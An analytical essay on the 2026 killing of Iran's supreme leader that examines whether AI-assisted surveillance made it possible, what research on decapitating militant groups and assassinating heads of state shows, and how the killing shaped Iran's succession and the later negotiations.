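Another strike in that war hit a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. Israel had followed the participants through Tehran's cameras, according to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary that Kang and Mednick cite. If Israel knew that Pezeshkian, Iran's head of government, was in the room, it had risked killing a foreign leader eight months before it killed Khamenei.

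Khamenei himself survived the June war. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said there had been no opportunity to target him, probably because he had gone into a bunker and stopped communicating. Trump claimed at the time that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding and could have killed him. Whichever of them was right, Israel already had its targeting system in June, so the system was not enough by itself. By February, unlike in June, the two governments had decided to kill him and he was within reach.

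The Wall Street Journal's article lists the capture of Nicolás Maduro, eight weeks before the Iran war, among the high-profile missions in which American forces used Claude, and George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) repeats the point. Neither describes what Claude did. It might have analysed intelligence on Maduro's guards or summarised routine documents for a staff officer. The raid is good evidence that American forces now use language models in operations against foreign leaders, but not that the models make those operations possible.

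### Would the strike have happened without AI?

Probably, although Israel would have needed more people to prepare it and might have been less confident on the day.

Khamenei's choice to be above ground mattered most. He had two bunkers, and one person told the Financial Times that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either. Four weeks later, Israeli officials were still amazed that he and his commanders had gathered in central Tehran while an American fleet waited nearby. "Nobody can explain it," one said, though there are partial explanations. Iran and the United States were due to continue nuclear talks the following week, and Oman, the mediator, had called the latest round fruitful. Israeli officials believed that Khamenei felt safer in daylight. He had also said publicly that his own life mattered little to the fate of the Islamic Republic. AI has no known connection with his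 decision, and better software would not have brought him within range if he had gone to a bunker that morning.

Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm that a target is where the attackers expect him to be. Israel's cameras and phone intercepts showed officials heading for the meeting, but both people familiar with the operation said that the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. An informant is a useful check on surveillance because he may know whether the target is actually there. Informants can also lie, so attackers have reason to want the cameras as well.

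Israel might still have attacked without the source, relying on its own surveillance, but the source's word alone might not have satisfied two independent officers. Hacking and bribery therefore look more important than the software, because it would have had nothing to sort without them.

Long-range missiles let the Israeli jets hit the compound from far outside Tehran. Control of the air probably mattered more after the strike, when drones and fighters could patrol over Iran all day and strike whenever a target appeared.

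The officials, however, claim that AI made useless data useful. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who directs Iran research at a Tel Aviv institute, said that it let Israel exploit data that "was always available but was previously impossible to process". The claim is plausible. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Kang and Mednick that people who hacked cameras used to have to locate their target themselves, and that AI can now do much more of this automatically.

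But "always available" is too strong, because the Israeli officials themselves say that many of these capabilities came into use only after an exchange of cyberattacks with Iran that began about five years earlier. Israel's access to Iranian networks and its ability to process what it found there therefore grew together, which makes it hard to tell which contributed more.

Khamenei's killing was also an unusually poor test of the claim. He lived and worked at a known address, Israel had years to prepare, and one camera with a good view of his guards' parked cars proved especially useful. A few analysts could have watched that camera without AI. Israel had penetrated the circles of Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser and Syria's Hafez al-Assad decades before it had such software, according to Sima Shine, a former Mossad official. It spared them because it considered enemy heads of state off-limits.

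Zimmt's argument is stronger for the 250 other officials. They had many homes, offices and fallback sites, and they started moving once the war began. No small team could have watched all their drivers and bodyguards at once. Iran restricted guards' use of mobile phones after the June war, but Israeli officials called this only a temporary setback because the guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. Software is well suited to finding those moments among millions of phone records. But the death toll doesn't show how many searches succeeded, because some strikes killed many people at once and others may have relied on informants.

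A firmer answer would require records showing whether the platform or a person first noticed that the meeting had moved, whether the platform's coordinates for Khamenei added anything to what the human source had reported, and how often the platform had put him in the wrong place during the previous year. Neither government is likely to release such records soon. Israeli officials have described their successes in some detail but have not published an error rate.

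## Did killing militant leaders with drones work?

Killing or capturing militant leaders probably shortened the lives of some armed groups, especially young ones, and probably helped some governments defeat insurgents. American drone strikes in Pakistan did serious damage to al-Qaeda, but armed groups there carried out more attacks after a drone killed their leader than after one missed him.

Most of the research is not about drones. The best-known studies cover leaders whom soldiers shot or police arrested, mostly before armed drones were common. Their findings differ partly because they include different groups and define success differently.

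### Why it is hard to measure

Killing militant leaders can seem to work better or worse than it does, because governments do not choose when to do it at random. Researchers call this the selection problem. A government that is winning has more informants and controls more territory, so it finds enemy leaders more easily, and their deaths then seem to cause a collapse that was already coming. A government that is losing may target leaders because nothing else has worked, and if the group keeps growing, the killings look useless or even harmful. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) suggested that the United States seemed to be escalating in Pakistan because it thought the militants were getting stronger.

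It is also hard to separate the effect of removing leaders from that of other measures taken at the same time. In *Does Targeting Cartel Leaders Work?*, Mannes looks back on his early study of the subject and recalls that some small left-wing groups in 1970s Europe folded after police arrested their leaders. But the police had usually arrested much of the membership too.

Whether targeted killings work also depends on how a government defines success. A group might disband, attack less often, kill fewer people or lose its war, and one of these can happen without the others. Israel's targeted killings, for example, made Hamas's attacks less deadly but more frequent, according to research by Daniel Byman that Johnston cites.

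### How long groups survive

*When Heads Roll* (2009), by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004. Jordan concluded that such targeting "is not an effective counterterrorism strategy" and often prolongs a group's life, as University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports. Among groups that lost a leader, 53 percent fell apart, compared with 70 percent of groups that did not, according to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011). Jordan also warned that the groups that survive may become deadlier as younger, more radical leaders take over, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2010).

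Bryan Price, a US Army officer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion three years later in *Targeting Top Terrorists*. He collected data on 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, including 204 cases in which a state killed or captured a group's top leader. By 2008, 71 percent of the groups that had lost a leader this way no longer existed, compared with 58 percent of the rest.

The choice of groups may explain part of this reversal. Price left out most groups that had carried out fewer than four attacks or had never killed anyone, because common databases include some very minor ones, such as a German group whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the interior ministry. Minor groups tend to vanish before anyone removes their leader, so including many of them makes groups that kept their leaders look short-lived. A group that lasts thirty years also has far more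 chances to lose a leader than one that lasts two, so a simple comparison can make losing a leader look like a cause of long life.

Price dealt with the timing with a survival model, which medical researchers use to compare patients' risk of death. For groups of the same age, the model estimates how much losing a leader changes a group's risk of ending. He found that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

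The effect depended heavily on the group's age. Losing a leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end. The effect fell by about half over ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty. Although the two researchers disagree about the policy, Jordan had also found that decapitation did little to groups more than twenty years old.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praised the study but pointed out that only 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years. If a group collapses a decade after its leader's death, something else may well have caused it. She has since expanded her research to more than a thousand cases in her book *Leadership Decapitation* and remains sceptical.

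The selection problem could also affect these results, since a dying group may find it harder to protect its leader. To test this, Price looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which are no more likely in failing groups. Groups that lost a leader this way were about 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that did not. This is useful evidence that leaders matter, but it comes from fewer than twenty cases and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Groups whose leaders resigned or were ousted also ended sooner, which could mean that any change of leader is dangerous to a group, or that groups in trouble tend to change leaders.

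Price thinks terrorist groups depend on their leaders because these groups are violent, secretive and held together by values more than pay. Jordan objects that some groups have built bureaucracies that make leaders easier to replace. Her example is al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose captured documents showed bureaucratic habits despite the risk of keeping such records. An American air strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006, when the group was still young. The group survived and, as Islamic State, seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014.

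### Comparing hits with misses

In 1916, during an American expedition into Mexico, agents infiltrated the camp of the rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his breakfast coffee. He reportedly drank at least half of it but became only mildly ill. The Americans chose Villa for good reasons, so it would be unfair to compare his band with one they had ignored, but he survived the poison mostly by luck.

Johnston relied on that kind of luck, using a method that the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had applied to heads of state. He compared attempts that removed a leader with attempts that failed. All the leaders were important enough to attack, and if chance decided which attempts succeeded, the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. Any later difference would then be the effect of losing the leader.

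He found 118 attempts on the top leaders of insurgent groups in a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. In a typical year, a war in his data had about a 9 percent chance of ending, and the government had about a 5 percent chance of winning. When an attempt succeeded, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year than when an attempt failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 12 to 43 points and 18 to 46 points, but neither includes zero.

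The evidence that violence fell is weaker. Johnston found a drop in insurgent attacks only after adjusting for region and type of operation, and his simpler comparison showed no significant change.

Several things could still bias the comparison:

- **Success may not be pure luck.** A collapsing group produces more informers, and a government that controls the area can send soldiers instead of planting a bomb. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for bombings. Johnston adjusted for the method of attack, and his estimates hardly moved. The two sets also looked similar on most of the traits he checked, such as national income and the size of the army, although successful attempts tended to take place in more populous countries.
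- **The leader's death may be part of the victory.** The study matches deaths and outcomes by year, so it cannot always tell which came first. Johnston's list of removed leaders ends with Velupillai Prabhakaran of the Tamil Tigers, whom Sri Lankan troops killed in 2009 as they overran his last strip of territory. The death of Jonas Savimbi in Angola in 2002 is a much better case for the policy, because his movement agreed to a ceasefire about six weeks later, although it was already losing badly.
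- **Some cases may not be separate.** Seven of the 46 leaders on the list led Sikh groups in Indian Punjab, where the police crushed the whole insurgency by the mid-1990s. If those groups count as separate campaigns, one government success could appear several times.
- **A miss is also an event.** It can kill bystanders and anger the people around them, so a hit might look good only because misses do harm. Johnston tested this by comparing both kinds of attempt with similar years in which nobody tried, and found that failed attempts had little effect on the outcome of the war. Jordan answers that the harm could show up elsewhere, for example in civilian deaths.
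- **Some misses go unreported.** Governments like to hide their failures. Insurgents like to advertise them, which probably helps, but a leader who never noticed the attempt cannot tell anyone.

Even a perfect comparison of successful and failed attempts is of limited use to a government deciding whether to start a killing programme. The government needs to know how both compare with leaving the leaders alone. Jordan argues that researchers therefore also need to study groups that nobody attacked. Johnston tries to make this comparison by looking at years without an attempt, but he admits that it is more speculative because he could match those years only on things he could measure.

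He recommends killing leaders as part of a wider campaign and does not claim that it wins wars by itself. A reviewer of Jordan's book, writing in War on the Rocks, takes much the same view.

Johnston also found that killing leaders worked and that capturing them had no clear effect. Yet governments captured the leaders in all three successes he cites in his introduction (Peru's Shining Path, the Kurdish PKK and Italy's Red Brigades). He had data on few captures, so capture could still have a sizeable benefit. Price found no statistically significant difference between the effects of killing and capture. The research therefore provides little evidence that a leader has to die for the policy to work.

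### The strikes in Pakistan

Anouk Rigterink of Durham University applied the same method to drones in *The Wane of Command* (2021). She compared how often armed groups in Pakistan attacked after a drone killed their leader and after one missed him. Groups attacked more often after a hit, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from about 48 to 70 percent. Martin summarises the study in *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*.

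Rigterink's explanation is that leaders restrain their followers as well as direct them. A group's leader may want fewer attacks than his fighters do, perhaps because killing civilians reduces support for the group or because he wants to protect a truce. When he dies, his successor may struggle to stop local commanders from doing as they like. She found that this explained the pattern better than the alternatives she considered.

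The misses in Pakistan are not always easy to identify. In early 2010 officials and reporters announced that a drone had killed Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, but he reappeared in a video that spring. A drone did kill him in 2013. Random errors like this would usually hide an effect rather than create one. A more worrying possibility is that leaders may be easier to hit when they are preparing an offensive, because they meet more people and make more calls. The attacks that follow a leader's death may then be ones he had already planned.

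Rigterink and Johnston can both be right, because she counted attacks over a few months, while he looked mainly at whether wars ended. A group can increase its attacks for six months and still lose. The governments in his study also usually had soldiers on the ground who could exploit the confusion after a leader's death. The United States was attacking from the air in Pakistan, where it had no army, and Pakistani forces did not always follow up.

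Al-Qaeda's own letters suggest that the drone campaign hurt it. *Were Drone Strikes Effective?* (2022), a review of declassified Arabic correspondence among the group's senior leaders and operatives, concludes that the strikes lowered the quality of al-Qaeda's personnel, forced it to cut back on communications and other activities, and eventually drove it out of its haven in Pakistan. The letters are valuable evidence because their writers were not trying to impress an American audience. However, people asking their superiors for money or permission to leave may exaggerate their troubles.

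This is also consistent with Rigterink. Al-Qaeda was a small organisation of mostly foreign militants that needed time and safety to plan attacks abroad, while larger local groups carried out many of the attacks in Pakistan. Much of the damage to al-Qaeda also came from the constant threat to people at every level, so the letters are better evidence for the effect of the whole campaign than for the effect of killing the top leader.

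### Mexico's cartels

The most discouraging evidence comes from Mexico, where the government began a campaign against the leaders of drug-trafficking organisations in 2006 (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, 2015). *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* (Phillips, 2015) found that removing leaders sometimes reduced violence briefly, but that violence rose in the longer term. The brief reduction came only after arrests of mid-level leaders, not after killings.

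Phillips wrote in Good Authority that Mexico's homicide rate rose from about 8 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 23 in 2011, while the government was capturing major traffickers. It is unclear from the national figures how much of that increase the captures caused, so local comparisons are more informative. In *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*, García-Ponce (2026) cites research in which homicides rose by more than 30 percent over six months in municipalities where the authorities had removed a kingpin.

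García-Ponce explains that deputies fight over the succession and rival cartels try to take territory from the weakened one. Local cells also lose the supervision that kept them in the drug trade, and some turn to extortion and kidnapping. This resembles the loss of control that Rigterink described in Pakistan. Unlike terrorist groups, cartels supply a market. Customers still want drugs after a trafficker dies, and someone will fight to supply them.

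On 22 February 2026, six days before the attack on Khamenei, Mexican forces with American intelligence support killed Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, the head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Within hours the cartel retaliated in 20 states, burning vehicles and blocking roads. García-Ponce thought the cartel's loose structure might prevent a war of succession, because its regional bosses were used to running their own territories.

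### Hamas and Hezbollah

Israel has been killing leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah for more than 30 years. In 1992 it killed Hezbollah's leader, Abbas al-Musawi. His successor, Hassan Nasrallah, led the group for the next 32 years and made it much stronger. After Israel killed Hamas's chief bomb-maker, Yahya Ayyash, in 1996, four bus bombings in direct response killed more than 50 people, according to a history that Jordan cites. Israel killed Hamas's founder and then his successor within a month in 2004, and Hamas won the Palestinian elections less than two years later.

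In 2024 Israel's killings reached the top leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. An Israeli attack in Tehran killed Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in July. Israeli jets killed Nasrallah in September, and another strike killed his presumed successor a week later. In October Israeli soldiers ran into Yahya Sinwar, who had replaced Haniyeh, by chance and killed him. Aircraft, agents and infantry carried out most of these killings, so they provide little evidence about drones in particular.

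Both groups were well over twenty years old, the age at which Price found that losing a leader may stop mattering. Both survived, so the killings failed if the measure is collapse. But Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire in November 2024 and dropped Nasrallah's condition that the war in Gaza end first, a significant gain for Israel. Hamas put a committee in charge and kept fighting for much of the next year. It released its last living hostages only under the ceasefire of October 2025.

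It is hard to say how much of Hezbollah's retreat resulted from Nasrallah's death, because in the same few weeks Israel also blew up thousands of the group's pagers, bombed its missile stores and invaded southern Lebanon. Comparing Hezbollah with Hamas doesn't isolate the effect of killing a leader either. Hezbollah could stop fighting and expect to survive, whereas Israel had declared that it would destroy Hamas, which gave Hamas's next leaders less reason to give in.

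### What carries over to states

Most states should survive the killing of a leader. They have written rules of succession, salaried officials and armies with their own chains of command. Nearly all are also more than twenty years old, the age after which the effect of killing a leader seems to fade for terrorist groups. If Jordan is right that bureaucracy protects militant groups, it should protect governments even more. A dictatorship that depends on one man may be more like the terrorist groups Price studied, especially if the dictator has weakened every institution that could replace him.

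The usual measures of success, such as whether a terrorist group ceases to exist, don't apply well to states. A country whose government falls still has people, territory and weapons, and someone will take control of them. Johnston's result is also hard to apply to an air war between states. An insurgency that loses its leader faces a nearby army that can defeat it, whereas Israel could kill much of Iran's leadership without having an army in Iran.

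The finding about control may matter more for states than for militants. A state's forces have missiles instead of car bombs, so they could do far more damage if they became harder to restrain after a leader's death. But professional armies are more disciplined than militias, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

Targeting leaders probably disrupts governments as it disrupted al-Qaeda. Ministers who fear that their phones will lead a missile to them have to choose between governing and hiding. Iran's foreign minister faced this problem after the strike on Khamenei, when he was cut off from other senior leaders for three days.

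Robert Pape, a political scientist who studied air power, argued in the 1990s that killing leaders had never succeeded in coercing another state in war. He reasoned that individuals are hard to find and kill, that their deaths change policy less than attackers expect, and that succession is unpredictable in many states, especially in wartime. Better targeting software would help attackers find leaders, but it would not make a successor more willing to give in.

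## What happens to a state after its leader is killed?

When a leader is killed, a successor usually takes over within days and the state carries on. Countries became somewhat more likely to move toward democracy after their autocrat was assassinated, but most of the assassins were locals. Governments that remove another country's leader by force have a worse record. In Iran, Ali Khamenei's son succeeded him nine days after the strike, and nine months later the war still had no settlement.

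### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

The best evidence on national leaders comes from *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), whose method Johnston later applied to insurgents. The paper covers assassination attempts on all national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Of the 298 attempts, 59 killed the leader.

Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones. They concentrated on the 251 attempts in which the attacker used his weapon, because when the police stop a plot in advance, its failure may depend more on their work than on luck. Once a bomb goes off, luck matters a great deal. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near the spot where he had been speaking.

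Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow regular procedures, and the effects were still visible ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions.

A 13-point difference in the chance of moving toward democracy is large for the death of one person, but in about 87 of every 100 autocracies, whether the assassin succeeded made no difference to that outcome. Some of the gap may also come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives one has a reason to crack down, and his crackdown makes the countries where the assassin succeeded look better by comparison.

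Small conflicts tended to get worse after a leader's death. Weaker evidence suggests that large wars ended sooner, but few leaders died during one, so this result is a poor basis for policy.

These results may not predict what happens when a foreign state does the killing, because foreign states killed only about ten leaders in the same 130 years and the estimates mostly reflect killings by domestic assassins. After a domestic assassination, the opposition is free to compete for power, but after a foreign air strike, the government can accuse it of collaborating with the attacker, and people who disliked the leader may still rally against the country that bombed them.

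A military strike rarely kills only the leader. The strike on Khamenei's compound also killed much of Iran's high command, and weeks of bombing followed. Jones and Olken estimated the effect of losing one person. Nobody has a comparable set of successful and failed attempts to estimate the effect of losing much of a government at once.

*The Political Consequences of Assassination* (Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn, 2008) examined all assassinations of heads of state between 1952 and 1997 and found that they caused the most instability where succession was informal and unregulated. A state with a written succession procedure and people willing to follow it should therefore cope better, even if it is a dictatorship.

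### When another state removes the leader

Regime change imposed from abroad is closer to what the attackers wanted in Iran. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied 70 twentieth-century cases in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013). On average, replacing one ruler with another did not make a country more democratic. Interveners who also built institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, had little success unless the country was already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan met most of those conditions, and the victors also occupied both countries for years.

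Downes extended the work to about two centuries of cases in *Catastrophic Success* (2021). He found that imposed regime change made civil war more likely and the next leader more likely to lose power violently. It did not reduce the chance of later conflict between the intervening state and its target.

He gives two main explanations. First, overthrowing a government can break up its army, sending thousands of armed men home aggrieved and unpaid, as happened in Iraq after 2003. Second, the new leader has to please both the foreign patrons who installed him and the people he governs, who usually want different things. Obeying the patrons risks a revolt, but listening to the public may lead the patrons to see the new leader as hostile too.

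Intervening governments pick troubled countries, so some of those civil wars might have happened anyway. Downes tried to adjust for this by comparing similar countries, but nobody can adjust for everything an intervening government knew. His findings also apply only partly to Iran. Israel and the United States killed the leader without occupying the country or choosing his successor, so Iran's army stayed together and its new leader owed them nothing. That avoided both dangers Downes describes, but it left the attackers with no control over who came next.

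### Iran's succession

On the day of the strike, Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the attack would create the conditions for them to do so. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reportedly planned to set off an uprising with several days of strikes and assassinations.

If Iran suddenly loses its supreme leader, the constitution gives his duties to a council of three until the Assembly of Experts elects a successor. President Masoud Pezeshkian, the senior cleric Alireza Arafi and the chief justice formed that council on 1 March, after the country had gone about a day without a formal head of state.

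The election went less smoothly. The assembly met online on 3 March, after several attempts to meet in person failed for security reasons. Commanders of the Revolutionary Guard reportedly pressed members to vote for Mojtaba Khamenei, and members who opposed him got little time to speak. He won the necessary two-thirds majority. Ali Larijani, the security chief, reportedly objected that an online vote was invalid and wanted to delay the announcement because it might get the new leader killed. The assembly met again, and on 9 March Iran announced that Mojtaba Khamenei was supreme leader.

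He might not have won in peacetime. His father had reportedly opposed his succession and, during the June 2025 war, named three other clerics as possible successors. The moderate faction backed a former president, Hassan Rouhani, and Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder. According to The New York Times, anger at the killing and a wish to avenge it helped turn the assembly against them. If that is right, the strike changed who governs Iran, but in favour of the candidate the Guard wanted.

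No large uprising followed. This is weaker evidence against the attackers' plan than it looks, because bombs were falling, the security forces were willing to shoot protesters, and Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had told his supporters to wait for his signal. But the planners could have foreseen all of this, and the CIA's director had reportedly called Netanyahu's outline of the plan "farcical" before the war.

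American officials then changed their account of the aim. Trump argued that killing so many leaders was itself regime change. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the objectives had ever involved the leadership, and in June Trump claimed that he had "never cared about regime change". By early September he was again calling on Iranians to rise up. The attempt to replace the government failed, judged by what he and Netanyahu announced on 28 February. The leaders changed, but their offices, the constitution and the Guard's influence survived.

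### From the ceasefire to December

Killing the supreme leader on the first morning did not end the fighting. An Israeli strike killed Larijani on 17 March, and the American bombing went on for more than five weeks.

By early April there was a ceasefire, though each side accused the other of violating it. Vice President JD Vance flew to Pakistan for the most senior meeting between the U.S. and Iranian governments since 1979, according to Axios' *Vance heads to high-stakes Iran talks* (2026), but it did not settle the war. In May, Trump called off a planned attack at the request of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and Vance said the talks were making good progress (DW, 2026).

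A deal in June was supposed to halt the war, and further talks were due to begin in Switzerland on 21 June. According to The Daily Wire, just as Iran's negotiators were arriving, Iran responded to Israeli attacks in Lebanon by announcing that it was closing the Strait of Hormuz again. The ceasefire later broke down, and the United States bombed Iran again around the beginning of September.

Diplomacy continued through the autumn without a settlement. In late October Iran rejected a Qatari proposal. A senior Iranian official called it "not an offer" and ruled out any flexibility on nuclear policy (International Business Times, *Qatar Presented Iran a New Proposal to End the War*, 2026). Three days later, amid reports of progress in Doha, Mojtaba Khamenei did not mention the talks and warned that if Israel and the United States attacked again, Iran alone would decide when and how the war ended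 (Ben Ari, *'Only we will decide when it ends'*, 2026). Iranian state television described the situation as "neither war nor peace" (Press TV, *Leader puts premium on fulfillment of Iran’s conditions for ending war*, 2026).

That description was still fair in early December. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the supreme leader had not given permission for nuclear negotiations (Naharnet, *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks*, 2026). The same day, Iran's navy reported that a tanker had caught fire after striking a mine in the Strait of Hormuz (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks*). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said war could break out again at any moment, but that a settlement was possible if Trump's aim was to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons (Iran International, *Araghchi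 tells Tucker Carlson war could erupt 'at any moment'*, 2026).

The attackers did better on their military aims. Trump says that Iran has lost its air force and all 159 of its naval vessels. Even if he is right, the bombing did that, and would have done much of it if Khamenei had not been killed. Israel and the United States still had no agreement on the nuclear programme, which in June 2025 they had put ahead of killing him, and they needed his son's permission to get one.

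### Who can make a deal, and who would trust one?

On 12 October 2026 Trump told a rally in Ohio that "we might have gone too far with the leaders", because Washington no longer knew whom it was dealing with. The Jerusalem Post's *US struggles to negotiate with Iran as leaders killed in strikes* adds that Vance had said he was unsure how Iran's leadership was making decisions. Trump's remark is more believable because it was an awkward admission about his own war, although he was campaigning and tends to exaggerate how completely Iran has been beaten.

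To end a war by agreement, each side needs someone who can accept terms and make his own forces comply. Ali Khamenei had that authority in Iran for more than 36 years, and in 2015 he let his government sign a nuclear deal that many hardliners hated. A new leader who owes his election to the Revolutionary Guard may find it harder to impose terms that the Guard dislikes.

The early talks fit this account. In late March, Iranian officials told mediators they were still waiting for "top leadership" to approve a meeting, according to Axios' *Vance's greatest challenge* (2026). In May, Vance described the leadership as fractured and thought the Iranians might not be clear about what they wanted (Dawn's *US VP Vance says position of Iranian negotiators 'unclear'*, 2026).

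There are two good reasons not to blame all of this on the killings. First, Vance was already complaining before the war. Fox News reported in February that he found it "bizarre" that American negotiators could not talk to Ali Khamenei himself. Second, Vance may be wrong that Iran's leadership is split between negotiators and radicals. Chatham House's *Iran's calculus* argues instead that Iranian officials mostly agree that they will negotiate, and disagree about what should happen first and how much pressure to apply beforehand. Eslami's statement in December supports this reading a little, since it suggests that someone is in charge and is refusing. But refusing a deal is much easier than enforcing one, so Mojtaba Khamenei's authority remains largely untested.

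A successor may also be unable to trust a promise that he will be safe. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" is useless if the other person expects to be shot anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called the general difficulty a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a deal to fighting but fail to reach one because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

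An attacker that gets better at killing leaders does not necessarily get better at coercing them, because the same skill makes it more dangerous both to fight on and to trust the attacker's word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new leader thinks he has a 40 percent chance of dying if he fights on. If he is sure the attacker will spare him once he signs a deal, he has a strong reason to sign. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker will kill him afterwards, signing lowers his risk of dying by only 10 points. If negotiating also means leaving his bunker, using a phone and meeting mediators, he may put the risk of a deal at 50 percent, in which case he is safer at war.

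Iran's leaders had good reasons for distrust. The attack that killed Khamenei came days before another scheduled round of nuclear talks. While Vance was flying to Pakistan in April, Trump made what Axios called a thinly veiled threat to kill Iran's leaders if they did not cooperate. The New York Times reported that American officials feared Israel wanted to kill Araghchi and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, during the negotiations. *Trump Officials Discuss Killing More Iranian Leaders* (DeCamp, 2026) relays that report on Antiwar.com, a website that opposes the war.

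Two days after the Ohio rally, Trump told another crowd that Tehran had asked him to promise not to kill any more leaders, and that he had agreed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remarks in *承认自己“过火”，特朗普承诺不再斩首伊朗领导人* (2026), citing Fox News. If his account is accurate, Iran's surviving leaders took the threat seriously enough to bargain over it. But the promise gives them little protection, because it does not bind Israel, which did most of the killing, and by late November American officials were again debating whether to kill more Iranian leaders.

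A written guarantee backed by other governments would be worth more. Qatar or Pakistan could make a breach embarrassing and refuse to mediate again, though neither could stop an Israeli airstrike.

### The case for killing a leader

The best-supported argument for the strike is that it paralysed the government. Araghchi spent three days cut off from his senior colleagues, and the Assembly of Experts could not safely meet in one room. Several of the people who would have directed Iran's response died in the same few minutes as Khamenei. An attacker who mainly needs to slow the other side for a day or two while aircraft destroy its air defences could reasonably value this paralysis highly.

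Iran's paralysis does not seem to have lasted. An interim council was in place within a day, and in June Iran could still threaten to close one of the world's most important shipping routes. Paralysis also makes it harder to end the fighting, because a government that cannot get orders to its missile crews cannot tell them to stop firing.

Supporters can also argue that a successor who has seen what happened to his predecessor will be more careful. Venezuela is their best example. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim leader under American pressure. The United States had removed only Maduro, leaving a deputy who could take over and had something to lose. Trump had hoped for something similar in Iran, but he acknowledged that the strikes had killed many of the people who might have filled that role. The request for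 a promise of safety, if Trump reported it correctly, shows that Iran's leaders were afraid. But there has been no agreement so far, and Mojtaba Khamenei has not sounded deterred.

The strongest moral argument for killing a leader is that it may save many other people. Roughly half of Germany's military deaths in the Second World War came after July 1944, when German officers tried and failed to kill Hitler with a bomb. If they had killed him, taken control of the army and made peace, they might have saved millions of lives, including those of many civilians. Sometimes a single leader is the obstacle to peace. After Stalin died of natural causes in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders wanted to end the Korean War, and the armistice came that July.

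In both examples, though, people inside the country were ready to take power and change course. The German officers had a government in waiting, and Stalin's colleagues already held office. Neither case shows that a foreign enemy can get the same result by killing a leader and hoping for a better one. Johnston's finding that insurgencies ended sooner after a leader's death and Jones and Olken's weaker result on large wars give the argument some statistical support, but neither study is mainly about one state bombing another.

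The strike that killed Iran's leader opened the war. A missile hit a school in Minab the same day, and weeks of bombing followed. The war might have been longer or bloodier if he had lived to direct it, but there is no way to check. The claim that his death saved lives also assumes that the war would have happened anyway, but nuclear talks were due the following week, and the attackers could have waited.

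## Does AI change a government's decision to kill a foreign leader?

AI can change the decision without changing the norm. A government that fears condemnation as much as ever may still kill a foreign leader if software makes success likely enough. The norm erodes only if governments later face milder consequences for such killings, which depends mostly on how other governments react. Surveys suggest that many people accept drones and AI-assisted targeting, but the main experiments did not include questions about killing a head of state.

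### A simple model

Suppose a government is considering a strike on a foreign leader. Let p be the chance that the strike kills him, B the benefit if it does, and F the cost of failure, such as exposing an informant. R is the cost of retaliation. N is the cost of breaking the norm, which might include sanctions, lost allies or a scandal at home. The government pays R and N whether or not the leader dies, so it strikes if

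pB − (1 − p)F − R − N > 0

Rearranging this gives the chance of success the government needs:

p > (F + R + N) / (B + F)

The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| Situation | B | F | R | N | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| The norm has disappeared | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The leader's death achieves little | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.33 (impossible) |
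| The rival can strike back in kind | 30 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 1.1 (impossible) |
| The rival can strike back in kind, and the norm has disappeared | 30 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the starting case, a government with a 30 percent chance of success expects to lose 25 points by striking. If better intelligence raises that chance to 85 percent, the government expects to gain 2.5 points, so it strikes. N is 10 in both cases, so the new capability leads the government to break the norm even though the norm is as strong as before.

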